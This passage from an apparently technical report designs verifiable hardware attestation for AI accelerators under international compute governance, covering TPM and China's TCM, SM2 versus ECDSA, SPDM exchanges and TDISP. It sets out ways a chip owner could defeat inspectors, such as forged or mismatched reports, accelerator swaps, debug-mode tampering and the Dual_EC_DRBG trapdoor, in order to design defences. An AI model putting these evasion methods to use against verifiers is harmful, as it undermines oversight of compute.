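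The banks also depend on the start-up code to fill them correctly, because TPM2_PCR_Extend accepts a ready-made hash for each bank and cannot check that the hashes describe the same file. If the code fills one bank but not the other, the register in the unfilled bank still holds zeros, and an attacker can later extend it with the measurements of approved firmware. Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this kind in its Surface Pro 3 tablet in 2021 (CVE-2021-42299). A governance specification should require the unchangeable first code in the chip to calculate both hashes from the same bytes, and a conformance test should fail any chip that leaves an active bank empty.

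### How closely the Chinese module follows the TPM

China rewrote the TCM's command interface in the National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), which took effect in July 2021 and replaced an edition from 2012. According to its foreword, the chapter on commands refers to part 3 of the 2015 ISO standard for the TPM, and the appendix on data structures refers to part 2. The resemblance is easy to see:

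| TPM 2.0 | TCM | Function |
|---|---|---|
| TPM2_Startup | TCM2_Startup | Initialises the module after power-on |
| TPM2_Shutdown | TCM2_Shutdown | Prepares the module for losing power |
| TPM2_Load | TCM2_Load | Loads a key or other protected object |
| TPM_RC_INITIALIZE | TCM2_RC_INITIALIZE | Error: the start-up command is missing or unexpected |
| TPM_RC_PCR_CHANGED | TCM2_RC_PCR_CHANGED | Error: a register changed after a check that relied on it |

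Both the names and the behaviour match. Each module distinguishes a full reset, a restart that keeps some of the saved state, and a wake-up that also keeps the registers. The National Cryptography Administration's standard uses the extend formula from the example above.

The Chinese standard's cryptography still differs, as it cites the national standards for SM2, SM3 and SM4, adds requirements for SM2 encryption, and relies on Chinese standards for certificates and for testing random numbers. Its event log must record the register's old and new values and the completion time, whereas the TCG's log format for PCs has the register number, the event type, the hashes and a description. A verifier would need a translation step to read both logs. The standard's foreword names the 2015 editions of the ISO standard, so features that the TCG has added to the TPM since then are not automatically added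 to the TCM.

Software can still treat the two modules almost alike. Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, builds a small secure processor into its CPUs, and the developer chench00 added a driver for the TCM on that processor to a version of *linux*. The driver registers the TCM with the kernel's existing TPM code and marks it as a TPM 2.0 device. This can work only if the TCM accepts TPM 2.0's format for at least the commands the kernel sends at start-up. In a companion driver, chench00 describes a TPM on the same secure processor as "fully compatible" with the TCG's commands. The two drivers are nearly identical apart from the device names.

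Hygon's design suggests that a chipmaker can support both families on the same hardware by adding firmware. However, the compatibility claim comes from Hygon itself, and the hardware is a CPU, not an accelerator. Loongson, another Chinese processor maker, has also put TPM 2.0 functions in its firmware, according to its developer gaojuxin09 (2025).

### Two modules on the market

The two markets remain separate even though the commands are similar. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* says that the integrated TPM is not supported in mainland China, where customers can instead install a small adapter card with either a TCM or a TPM. Lenovo can sell the same server in both markets, but a customer has to choose a module, and a verifier that contacts the server needs to know which one the server has.

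China tried to make its own module compulsory when it revised GB/T 29244, its security standard for printers, scanners, fax machines and copiers. SESEC reports that an early draft would have required the TCM, shut foreign suppliers out of government procurement and ruled out supply disruptions for political or diplomatic reasons. The drafters dealt with the procurement and political clauses in the 2023 draft for public comment. Foreign suppliers then opposed the TCM requirement, arguing that replacing the TPM in their mid-range and high-end machines would cost too much. The final standard, released in September 2024, makes the TCM optional.

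The suppliers' stated objection was cost, not the quality of the Chinese algorithms. If a maker can add a second suite in firmware, as Hygon apparently has, that objection is much weaker. It will be strongest for chips already in production, whose root of trust nobody can change. The case also concerned a recommended standard for ordinary office equipment, and China may be less willing to compromise over accelerators in sensitive data centres.

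### Can a state trust its rival's algorithms?

Dual_EC_DRBG is the best-documented reason for suspicion. It was a random number generator in a 2006 NIST standard and in an ISO standard. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Starting with a secret number s, it outputs the x-coordinate of sQ without the first 16 bits, then uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever chose P and Q could know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives d × sQ = sP, which reveals the next secret and every output after it. The numbers would look random to anyone without d. NIST's standard did not adequately explain where the points came from.

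In September 2013 the New York Times reported that memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from its guidance in 2014.

A rigged generator could let an attacker forge a governance chip's reports. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number k, and the signature contains two values, r and s, that satisfy s = (e + r × d) / k, where e is the hash of the message, d is now the chip's private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. Anyone who can predict k can solve this for d and then sign reports as the chip. SM2 signatures have the same weakness. Statistical tests of randomness don't protect against this, because a rigged generator's output can pass them. A safer rule would require the chip to hash together the outputs of two generators,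 one for each side, built to a design that side accepts, so that an attacker would have to predict both.

Hidden flaws in other algorithms would hurt the two sides differently. Suppose State B's chips use only SM2 and SM3. If State B knew a secret way to forge SM2 signatures, it could invent reports of good behaviour. If it could find a second input with a given SM3 hash, it could run altered firmware that matched the reference value. If the chips instead used only American algorithms and State A knew a secret flaw in them, State A could forge a report showing unapproved firmware and accuse State B of cheating. Each side therefore has a reason to insist on an algorithm of its own, whoever owns the chips.

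No practical attack on the full versions of SM2 or SM3 appears to be public. Outsiders can study both, and both have been in ISO standards since 2018, according to the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). SM4 followed in 2021. But Dual_EC_DRBG was also in an ISO standard, so international adoption is weak evidence that an algorithm is free of hidden flaws. Many years of public analysis are better evidence, but not proof for a government that suspects its rival of keeping some findings secret.

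### One suite, a choice of suites, or two signatures

**One agreed suite** would be the simplest to build and test. Every chip would contain the same few algorithms, every verifier would need one set of software, and the root of trust would stay small. The states might accept a suite based on its public record, which may be reasonable when the stakes are low. But a single flaw would undermine every report, and one state would probably have to accept its rival's algorithms. National rules are also an obstacle. Thales, which makes hardware for storing keys, lists one SM2 signature method as not approved under FIPS, the American federal standards (*CKM_SHA1_SM2DSA*). That method pairs SM2 with the outdated SHA-1, so the listing doesn't show whether SM2 alone would be approved. China also has its own certification system for products that contain cryptography.

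**A choice of suites** is the TPM 2.0 approach. Each maker picks from a list, and each report shows which suite the chip used. Makers have little extra work, but the verifier must support every suite on the list. This solves compatibility but not trust. State B would naturally choose SM2 and SM3, and State A would then have to rely on them alone when checking State B's chips. If a chip supports more than one suite, its owner might also steer the verifier towards the weakest. The chip can prevent this by listing all its supported suites in the signed report, so that the verifier can accept only the best one.

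**Two signatures on every report** would address the trust problem. The chip would assemble one report containing its identity, the verifier's fresh challenge and the measurements from both banks. It would sign the report with ECDSA and SHA-256, and again with SM2 and SM3. A verifier would accept the report only if both signatures were valid, so an attacker would have to break at least one algorithm in each pair to forge it. Altered firmware would have to match the approved image under both hash functions, which is at least as hard as matching it under the stronger of the two.

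Both signatures must cover the same report, and the certificates for the two keys must identify the same chip. Otherwise an owner could combine an ECDSA report from an unaltered chip with an SM2 report from an altered one. An inspectorate could approximate this with existing TPMs that support both suites by sending the same challenge twice and requesting a signature from a different key each time. SPDM supports separate certificate banks for different algorithms.

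The extra data is negligible with current algorithms. An ECDSA signature on a standard 256-bit curve and an SM2 signature each take 64 bytes. The larger burden is on the chip, which needs two private keys, two certificates and more code in the part that everyone must inspect. Two signatures don't protect against someone who breaks into the chip and extracts both keys, or against a maker that helps the owner cheat.

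The location check is a separate case because its timed step has to use symmetric encryption instead of signatures. *5G CATS* allows 10 microseconds for one encryption. At that speed, if a chip had to answer with both AES and SM4, the second encryption would add about 1.5 km to the radius of the circle, which is little when the circle is hundreds of kilometres wide.

Two signatures, one from each suite, seem the best default for chips that rival states will check. The specification could still let allies use a single suite, since they may not want to pay for the second. It should define the single-suite version as a separately named profile so that nobody confuses the two. Verifiers would support both suites in every case, because adding software to a verifier is much cheaper than changing a chip.

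### Diverging post-quantum standards

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, ECDSA and SM2. The United States and China are replacing them through separate programmes. NIST finalised its first post-quantum standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, and the US government wants industry to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. China has not chosen its algorithms yet. In March 2026 it expected to have national standards within three years, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* (2026), which cites Reuters.

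The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, which runs the Chinese programme, announced it in February 2025. The institute accepted new proposals for public-key and hash algorithms from 9 October 2025 until the end of April 2026, with updates until 30 June. It also plans to call for block ciphers, so China may eventually replace SM3 and SM4 along with SM2. The institute invited proposals from around the world but reserves the right to modify the winners. It does not appear to have announced any winners yet.

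The reasons for a separate programme resemble those for the TCM. The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* cites outside experts who attribute the decision to fear of American back doors and a wish for technological self-reliance. The institute's own explanation instead mentions the quantum threat and the needs of new technologies.

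The underlying mathematics may also differ. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) with extra algebraic structure that makes keys smaller and calculations faster. Quantum Zeitgeist's *China Forecasts National Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* reports that Chinese researchers are concentrating on "structureless" lattices, as in the S-Cloud+ algorithm. Avoiding the structure sacrifices some efficiency to give attackers less to exploit. The report is weak evidence of what China will standardise, because the competition is open to other designs.

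The two states' research communities are still connected. Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a co-inventor of ML-KEM and of two signature schemes, UOV and SNOVA. Both schemes are among the nine candidates that NIST moved to the third round of its contest for additional signatures (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). The two states could therefore end up with related algorithms, or even one in common. Their standards programmes have diverged, but it is too early to know how much their algorithms will differ.

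Adding a new algorithm sometimes takes more than a new identifier, as it did for the TPM. Version 185 of the TPM 2.0 specification, which the Trusted Computing Group announced in March 2026, adds ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older signature commands take a short hash of the message, but ML-DSA as the group adopted it signs the entire message, so the group had to define new commands that send a long message to the chip in pieces. The *Full Release Overview* from wolfSSL, a company that sells TPM software, counts three new identifiers and eight new commands.

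Post-quantum keys and signatures also need more space. An ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes at the middle security level, about 50 times as much as an ECDSA signature, and 4,627 bytes at the highest. Hygon's TPM and TCM drivers each set aside 4,096 bytes for a message, so the larger signature would not fit. The draft PC profile requires a TPM to accept stored items of at least 8,500 bytes, enough for one certificate at the highest security levels of both algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* treats that profile as the minimum for a post-quantum TPM. If China's algorithms produce even larger signatures, a report with two post-quantum signatures could reach 10 kilobytes or more. A data-centre network can easily carry a report of that size, but a small root of trust may have difficulty storing and processing it.

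The quantum threat is less urgent for governance reports than for secrets. An eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it decades later, but a quantum computer built in 2040 cannot retroactively answer a challenge that an inspectorate sent in 2027. It could still forge reports from any chip in service at that time, or fabricate an old log if the verifier had not kept a copy. The keys that last longest, such as a maker's root key, therefore need replacing first.

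NIST published its post-quantum standards in August 2024, and TPM support followed about 19 months later. If China finishes its own in early 2029 and TCM support takes equally long, no chip could support both suites under a finished standard before late 2030. A specification written now should leave room for both by using variable-length fields that can hold signatures of at least 16 kilobytes, allowing algorithms that sign whole messages, and reserving identifiers that each state can assign to its own standards. The code that checks firmware updates needs particular care because it is in the part of the chip that nobody can change. A maker could build in a hash-based signature check from the start, because the security of these signatures depends only on a hash function, and each state could choose its own hash function.

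## Getting a signed identity and firmware report from an accelerator

Most data-centre servers have a TPM on the motherboard, but an inspectorate cannot use its reports in place of the accelerator's own. An accelerator has its own processors and firmware, which the TPM cannot read. The TPM signs whatever hashes the host computer's software sends it, so if the host sends the hash of approved accelerator firmware while the accelerator runs something else, the TPM will sign the false value.

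The TPM's key also identifies the motherboard, not the accelerators. An owner could replace all eight accelerators in a server and still get the same reports from the TPM.

Host firmware can query each accelerator and record the responses in the TPM. *Post Quantum Design in SPDM for Device Authentication and Key Establishment* (2022), a paper from Intel, notes that the Trusted Computing Group's standard for platform firmware relies on SPDM to check devices. But the inspectorate would still have to trust the host to make the queries and record the responses accurately. If the accelerator signs its responses with its own key, the host can relay or block them but cannot change them without invalidating the signature.

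### An SPDM exchange, message by message

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) calls the side that asks the requester and the side that answers the responder. Here the inspectorate is the requester and the accelerator is the responder, with software on the host forwarding the messages. A full exchange has six steps:

1. **Version.** The inspectorate sends GET_VERSION, and the accelerator lists the SPDM versions it supports. They continue in one that both support, normally the newest.
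2. **Capabilities.** The inspectorate sends GET_CAPABILITIES. The reply contains a set of flags, which show for example whether the accelerator can sign its measurements, and the size of its message buffers.
3. **Algorithms.** In NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the inspectorate lists the algorithms it accepts. The accelerator picks one for each type of operation, such as signing or hashing.
4. **Certificate.** GET_DIGESTS fetches a hash of each certificate chain on the accelerator, and GET_CERTIFICATE fetches a chain itself. An inspectorate that already has the chain can skip the download.
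5. **Challenge.** The inspectorate sends CHALLENGE with a nonce, a 256-bit number that nobody else can predict. The accelerator returns a hash of its certificate chain, a summary hash of its measurements, a nonce of its own and a signature.
6. **Measurements.** GET_MEASUREMENTS asks for one measurement or all of them. If the inspectorate wants a signature, it includes another nonce.

Only the first three steps are required, so a chip can conform to SPDM without being able to prove its identity or report its firmware. The standard also allows a chip to return measurements that it cannot sign, which are useless to a verifier that doesn't trust the host.

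### What the signatures cover

Both sides keep a transcript that joins their messages in order. The signatures in steps 5 and 6 both cover the version, capability and algorithm messages. The step 5 signature also covers any certificate messages, the challenge, and the reply up to the signature itself. The step 6 signature also covers the measurement requests and replies.

The signature covers the early messages to prevent a downgrade attack. If the host deletes the strongest algorithm from the inspectorate's list so that the accelerator chooses a weaker one, the accelerator signs the shortened list. The inspectorate checks the signature against the full list, and the check fails.

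The measurement signature does not cover the certificate messages, so the inspectorate must check the signature with a key from a certificate it has already accepted. DMTF also lets an accelerator use one key for the challenge and another for the measurements, in which case the inspectorate must confirm that both keys belong to the same chip.

The nonces stop the owner from replaying a reply recorded before a firmware change. Even an owner with a trillion recorded replies would have about a 1 in 10^65 chance that one of them contained the right nonce.

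A fresh nonce does not prove that the measurements are fresh, however. SPDM allows an accelerator to return measurements from its last restart, which may have been months ago. Some accelerators can instead recompute all their measurements on request, and a flag in step 2 shows whether an accelerator can do this. But the code that recomputes them may be part of the firmware that the inspectorate suspects, whereas start-up measurements can come from the unchangeable first code in the root of trust. A governance specification should therefore require the start-up measurements and treat recomputed ones as extra evidence.

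The nonce also does not stop the host from forwarding a question to a different accelerator. The reply would be valid but would carry the other accelerator's identity, so the inspectorate must always check which accelerator sent it.

### From version 1.0 to an international standard

DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists what each version added:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
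| 1.0 | October 2019 | Device identity and measurements |
| 1.1 | July 2020 | Secure sessions; the device can also authenticate the requester |
| 1.2 | November 2021 | SM2, SM3 and SM4; certificate installation; long messages in chunks |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Multiple keys; richer measurements with a log; event notifications |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | Post-quantum algorithms; certificate banks |

A secure session is an encrypted channel between the requester and the device. A state might want one because the answers to its rival's questions will reveal serial numbers and settings, which the host or the network could otherwise read. The accelerator can also refuse to open a session until the inspectorate proves its identity. But both ends hold the session's encryption keys, so either could have written any message in it. The inspectorate therefore also needs the signed measurements if it wants to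 show its evidence to a third state.

Version 1.3 lets an accelerator hold several key pairs for the same algorithm, so that a maker can use separate keys for different purposes. It also adds a measurement log that works like the TPM's start-up log. During a session, an accelerator can now notify the inspectorate when a measurement changes, so the inspectorate doesn't have to ask repeatedly.

A certificate bank, new in version 1.4, is a set of up to eight slots for certificate chains that use the same signing algorithm. A chip with three signing algorithms has three banks. In earlier versions, the algorithm the two sides agreed on in step 3 determined which certificates the requester could reach. The new commands for managing slots work on any bank, whatever algorithm the two sides are using.

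SPDM is now an international standard as well, although the international edition is older than DMTF's current one. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), numbered ISO/IEC 25706:2026, came out in February 2026. DMTF wrote the text, and ISO and IEC adopted it through a procedure for existing industry specifications, as they had done with the TPM. The collection contains four DMTF documents:

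| Document | Subject | Version |
|---|---|---|
| DSP0274 | SPDM itself | 1.3.1 |
| DSP0275 | Carrying SPDM over MCTP, a protocol for managing components inside a server | 1.0.2 |
| DSP0276 | Carrying encrypted SPDM messages over MCTP | 1.2.0 |
| DSP0277 | The format of encrypted messages | 1.2.0 |

The international standard therefore includes the Chinese algorithms, multiple keys and the measurement log, but not post-quantum algorithms or the commands for managing banks. A specification that cites ISO/IEC 25706 would need to cite DMTF's version 1.4 as well to cover these features, or omit them until a new edition adds them. When they published the standard, ISO and IEC had received no notice of patents that a chipmaker might need to license, though they warned that this could change.

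### One accelerator, two verifiers

Suppose an accelerator with serial number 7041 has one bank of certificates for ECDSA on the P-384 curve and another for SM2. An American and a Chinese verifier each want a report on its firmware, f. They question it in separate runs:

| | American verifier | Chinese verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms offered | ECDSA P-384 and SHA-384 | SM2 and SM3 |
| Certificate chain | From the P-384 bank | From the SM2 bank |
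| Nonce | n1 | n2 |
| Expected measurement | SHA-384(f), 48 bytes | SM3(f), 32 bytes |
| Signature | 96 bytes | 64 bytes |

Each verifier should offer only algorithms it trusts, because DMTF lets the accelerator choose any of those offered. If the accelerator supports none of them, it reports no selection and the run fails safely.

The measurements may differ from those expected in the table, because the verifier's list in step 3 covers the hash function for the transcript but has no field for the one that produces the measurements. The accelerator selects that hash function and reports which one it used. The Chinese verifier could therefore receive SHA-384 measurements signed with SM2 and have to rely on an American hash function. A governance profile should require the measurements to use the same suite as the signature.

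Two independent SPDM runs are enough if each verifier only needs a report it can trust. But chips that rival states check should sign each report under both suites, and SPDM 1.4 cannot do this in a single run because it allows only one signature algorithm at a time.

DMTF could in principle remove that limit. Intel's paper describes a prototype with a hybrid mode, in which the device uses a conventional algorithm and a post-quantum one together. But ECDSA and SM2 are both conventional, so even that mode could not combine them. DMTF left hybrid modes out of version 1.4.

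### Tying the two runs together

Each run begins with a new GET_VERSION message, which clears anything the accelerator and the requester had agreed on. Nothing in SPDM links the runs, and an owner could exploit this in at least two ways.

In one attack, the owner has a secret way to forge SM2 signatures and loads altered firmware on accelerator 7041. The owner has an unaltered accelerator, 7042, answer the American verifier and forges the SM2 report for 7041. Both signatures are valid, but no genuine report describes the altered chip. The other attack requires no forgery. If the two states approve different firmware, the owner can load the American-approved version for one run, then restart and load the Chinese-approved version for the other.

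Three additions would stop both attacks.

**The certificates must identify the same chip.** SPDM allows a certificate to identify a device by its public key alone, but the two banks contain different public keys. Both certificates should therefore include the serial number and a hash of the other bank's public key. Comparing the identities in the two certificate chains is essential here, although *Post Quantum Design in SPDM for Device Authentication and Key Establishment* warns that such a comparison adds significant complexity. The comparison should use the certificate for the chip's permanent key, because the temporary "alias" keys that some accelerators also create may change with each firmware update.

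**The nonces must come from the same request.** The American verifier chooses a random number a and the Chinese verifier a random number c. They then calculate:

- n1 = SHA-256(a ‖ c)
- n2 = SM3(a ‖ c)

Both results are 256 bits long, as an SPDM nonce must be. Each verifier knows that neither nonce existed before it chose its own number. Even if the Chinese verifier is on the owner's side, it therefore cannot reuse an old nonce for which the owner already has a good reply.

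**The reports must describe the same state.** The accelerator should include an identical record in both:

G = (serial number, restart count, update count, SHA-384 measurements, SM3 measurements)

The restart count goes up each time the chip starts, and the update count goes up each time its firmware or settings change. Neither ever goes down. A TPM includes similar restart counts in its signed reports. SPDM allows a measurement to be raw data instead of a hash, so the chip can send G as a measurement and the signature covers it. With a 16-byte serial number, two 8-byte counts and six measurements under each hash function, G would take 16 + 16 + 6 × (48 + 32) = 512 bytes.

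The verifiers accept the pair only if both signatures are valid, the nonces and certificates match as described above, and the two copies of G are identical. In the first attack, the honest reply contains serial number 7042, so the copies differ. In the second, the restart counts differ. Someone who can forge only SM2 signatures cannot change the copy of G that the P-384 signature covers.

A meter that counts computing work should stay outside G, because it will advance between the runs. The verifiers only need to check that the later reading is not lower than the earlier one.

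A maker could avoid the extra run by putting an SM2 signature in one of SPDM's free-form "opaque" fields. An ordinary SPDM verifier could not check that signature, so both sides would need custom code. Two standard runs are slower but use signatures that existing SPDM software can check.

### The size of the signatures

The signatures in these two runs are tiny. Those in a post-quantum version would not be. The table gives the sizes in bytes, with the last column adding up the keys and signatures in a chain of three certificates:

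| Algorithm | Signature | Public key | Chain of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | 576 |
| SM2 | 64 | 64 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 2,592 | 21,657 |

An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 48 times as long as a P-384 signature and 72 times as long as an SM2 signature, but the three differ in strength. Intel's paper would match P-384 with a post-quantum algorithm at the middle security level, where ML-DSA signatures are 3,309 bytes long. SM2 uses a 256-bit curve, so it is closer in strength to P-256.

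Buffer size may be a bigger problem than the total amount of data. DMTF lets a device accept as little as 42 bytes at a time. Longer messages can arrive in chunks, but support for chunks is optional, and a device also needs enough memory to assemble the whole message. A profile with post-quantum algorithms should require support for chunks and specify how large a message a device must be able to assemble.

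### Open code and the Chinese algorithms

Chipmakers can build on *libspdm*, DMTF's open reference implementation of SPDM, instead of writing their own. It is written in C and has code for both the requester and the responder. Nvidia's open Linux driver can include it, and libspdm's Linux build instructions cover LoongArch, the instruction set of the Chinese processor maker Loongson. An accompanying emulator lets developers run both sides of an exchange without hardware.

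The library's protocol code handles SM2, SM3 and SM4, but it relies on a separate cryptographic library to do the calculations. DMTF supplies connections to two such libraries, and they differ in what they support:

| Function | Through Mbed TLS | Through OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
| SM2 signatures | No | Yes |
| SM3 hashes | No | Yes |
| SM2 key exchange | No | No |
| SM4 encryption for sessions | No | No |

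A developer who uses OpenSSL can therefore produce the Chinese verifier's signed report today. A secure session that uses only Chinese algorithms would need another cryptographic library, which a Chinese chipmaker may well already have.

DMTF also advises developers not to mix the American and Chinese algorithm families. The protocol does not enforce this, because the accelerator selects its signature and hash algorithms separately. A profile should list the permitted combinations, such as P-384 with SHA-384 and SM2 with SM3, and require verifiers to reject all others.

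The code supports the post-quantum algorithms through OpenSSL, but it does not yet implement some messages from version 1.3 or the new messages in 1.4, which DMTF lists for future releases. The new 1.4 messages include the commands for managing certificate banks. The two-run method does not need these commands, because a verifier reaches each bank by negotiating its algorithm.

### What SPDM leaves open

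SPDM defines how an accelerator sends a measurement, but the maker decides which piece of firmware each measurement covers. Makers can also define their own data, and DMTF explicitly leaves the meaning of opaque data to them. SPDM also does not supply the reference values for approved firmware that a verifier needs.

SPDM has no messages for claims about workloads. Its measurements describe firmware, software and settings, so they can show that an accelerator started with approved code but not which model it trained or on what data. The log in version 1.3 could store a hash for each program or dataset that the accelerator loads, and DMTF has specified how to check such a log. Someone would still have to define the events to log and make sure the firmware records all of them.

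SPDM's timing rules are too loose for a location check. The accelerator sets its own time limit for cryptographic work by reporting an exponent x, which allows it 2^x microseconds. If x is 10, the limit is 1,024 microseconds, which would add about 154 km to the radius of the vacuum-speed circle. The accelerator can also request more time. These rules are for deciding when a requester should give up and try again, so the location check needs a separate exchange with a much stricter limit.

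SPDM does not cover metering. An accelerator could report a count of its operations as raw data in a measurement, but SPDM does not define a unit for the count or require it to survive a loss of power. SPDM also has no commands for licences.

### A governance profile of SPDM

A governance profile would make some of SPDM's options compulsory, narrow others, and define the missing data. The table sketches a first version:

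| Subject | SPDM 1.4 | Governance profile |
|---|---|---|
| Basic functions | Certificates, challenges and signed measurements are optional | All three are compulsory |
| Algorithms | The accelerator chooses each one separately | Only listed combinations; two runs for chips that rivals check |
| Measurement hash | The accelerator chooses | Same suite as the signature |
| Identity | A marker for the permanent identity certificate is recommended | The marker, serial number and hash of the other bank's key are compulsory |
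| Meaning of measurements | Mostly up to the maker | A fixed number and definition for each component, including policy settings |
| Time of measurement | May date from the last restart | Start-up measurements with restart and update counts |
| Debugging | The device can report its debug mode | Reporting is compulsory |
| Long messages | Chunks are optional | Compulsory for post-quantum algorithms |
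| Location, metering and workloads | Not defined | Separate optional modules |

The entry on debugging prevents an easy way of getting around the measurements. Engineers use debug modes to find faults, and an "invasive" mode may let them read a chip's keys or change its firmware while it runs. An owner could start an accelerator with approved firmware, pass every measurement check and then alter the code. DMTF advises against trusting a device in this mode, and under the profile a verifier would reject its report.

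The profile should also specify which certificate slot to use. Slot 0 in each bank normally holds the device's own identity chain, while the other slots may hold "generic" certificates that need not identify the device. Some devices can also work without certificates if the verifier received their public keys in a secure setting, such as the factory. A rival inspectorate will not have received the keys this way, so the profile should require certificates.

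SPDM can already carry the optional modules through its VENDOR_DEFINED_REQUEST message, which lets a company or standards body add its own commands. Other industry standards already run protocols on top of SPDM. A governance body could define a command that starts a timed location check or asks for a section of the workload log. SPDM does not sign replies to these commands by default, so any result that a third state may need to check, such as a meter reading, should also appear in the signed measurements.

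A drafter could base the core of this profile on ISO/IEC 25706, since the 2026 edition already supports both P-384 and SM2. Post-quantum algorithms could follow as an option that cites DMTF's version 1.4. This would give makers a stable text to build from now. The new definitions would mainly affect firmware, but makers must include the second private key, the restart counter and the first code that measures everything else before they manufacture the chip.

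## Extending trust from one accelerator to the host and the cluster

An accelerator that follows this profile can show which firmware it is running, but the server's main processor, the host, controls what work it does. The host loads the model and data, sends commands and collects the results. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for protecting work on neural processing units, lists several ways a malicious host can misuse a sound accelerator. For example, the host can order the chip to copy part of a model into the results, or use debugging tools to inspect the chip's memory. An operator who wants to hide a forbidden training run can similarly declare one program and have the host load another.

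The inspectorate therefore needs evidence about the host, the link between the host and the accelerator, and every other chip in the job.

### Attaching an accelerator to a protected virtual machine

Servers often divide their work among virtual machines, which are software versions of separate computers. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment, which prevents the hypervisor from accessing its memory. At first this protection covered only the processor, so an accelerator could not use the virtual machine's private memory.

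PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the PCI Express (PCIe) link between processors and devices, addressed this with the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes it as optional, so a chip can conform to PCIe without it. Makers have a commercial reason to include it because, as AMD points out, direct access to private memory can speed up data transfers.

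TDISP relies on a security manager at each end, a piece of trusted code on the host and another on the accelerator. Intel (2023) describes the process in its *TEE-IO Device Guide*:

1. The host's security manager opens an encrypted SPDM session with the accelerator and collects its certificate and measurements.
2. It uses the session to set keys for Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link then encrypts the packets and detects any that someone has altered or replayed.
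3. The hypervisor has the accelerator lock the settings of an interface, which can be the whole accelerator or a share of it.
4. The accelerator reports the locked settings, such as the memory ranges that belong to the interface.
5. The virtual machine checks the certificate, measurements and settings against its own policy. If it accepts them, it starts the interface, which can then use its private memory. If it refuses, the interface never gets that access.

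The first two steps happen once per accelerator, and the others happen once per interface. A virtual machine can accept several interfaces, but each interface can belong to only one virtual machine. A virtual machine that accepts even a small part of an accelerator must trust the security manager of the entire chip.

SPDM proves only the identity of the device at the other end when the session opens, so without IDE's link encryption, someone with a probe on the circuit board could replace the data afterwards. But Intel notes that devices need not protect virtual machines from denial of service. The operator can therefore still block any of these steps, so a verifier should treat a missing report as a failure.

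Intel's guide leaves less room for Chinese cryptography than SPDM does. A device must support RSA or ECDSA for signatures, SHA-256 or SHA-384 for hashing, and AES-256 for the session. A Chinese maker could add SM2 and SM3 but not offer them alone. IDE also encrypts with AES, so a version using only Chinese algorithms would need PCI-SIG to add SM4. The guide dates from February 2023 and covers TDISP 1.0, so a drafter should check whether PCI-SIG has since widened the choice.

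### When the configuration changes

At any moment, an interface is in one of four states:

| State | How the interface gets there | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The default, or after a stop command | The hypervisor can change its settings; it has no access to private memory |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | A lock command | The virtual machine can inspect its settings; it still has no access |
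| RUN | A start command | It can read and write private memory |
| ERROR | A forbidden change or a fault | It stops handling private data |

If the hypervisor changes the memory range of a running interface to redirect its data, the accelerator's security manager, which tracks the locked settings, detects the change and moves the interface to the ERROR state. Software must then unlock the interface, lock it again and fetch a new report before the virtual machine can decide whether to restart it.

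The hypervisor might instead try to change the settings while the virtual machine is still reading the report. To prevent this, the accelerator answers each lock command with a random number that the start command must repeat. If the hypervisor has unlocked and relocked the interface in the meantime, the number will have changed and the start command will fail. Cadence, a chip-design software company, lists such a mismatch among TDISP's error conditions.

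Developers have had to decide who may issue each command. In 2023, Kardashevskiy outlined an AMD plan in the Linux mailing-list thread *TDISP enablement* in which a single operation took the interface through both the locked and running states. Another developer objected that the interface should enter the running state only after the virtual machine had approved the device. The Linux patch *PCI/TSM* separates the roles more clearly. The hypervisor typically authenticates the device and sets up link encryption, while the protected virtual machine takes the interface from unlocked to locked to running. In Intel's sequence, the hypervisor locks the interface, which is also safe as long as the virtual machine inspects the settings afterwards and controls the move to running.

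Firmware updates need a separate rule because new firmware could alter the accelerator's behavior without changing the locked settings. The lock command can include a policy that forbids updates while the interface is locked. Intel also requires the accelerator to end its SPDM session when an update begins, if the host chose that policy when it opened the session. A governance profile should require at least one of these policies.

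All these safeguards alert software on the server, but none alerts the inspectorate. The accelerator could add to its signed record a count of the times an interface has left RUN. Otherwise the inspectorate depends on the virtual machine to report when this happens.

### Adding the processor's report

A processor with a trusted execution environment can sign a report on a virtual machine, including a measurement of the code the virtual machine started with. Intel's and AMD's reports both leave 64 bytes for data that the virtual machine chooses. The virtual machine can use this space to tie the processor's report to the accelerators' reports.

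Suppose a server has eight accelerators and the inspectorate sends a random number n. The virtual machine gathers a signed SPDM report from each accelerator, R1 to R8, and calculates:

D = SHA-512(n ‖ R1 ‖ … ‖ R8)

D is 64 bytes long. The virtual machine puts it in the free space and requests the processor's signature. The inspectorate then checks the signature, compares the virtual machine's measurement with a reference value, recalculates D, and checks the eight accelerator reports as usual.

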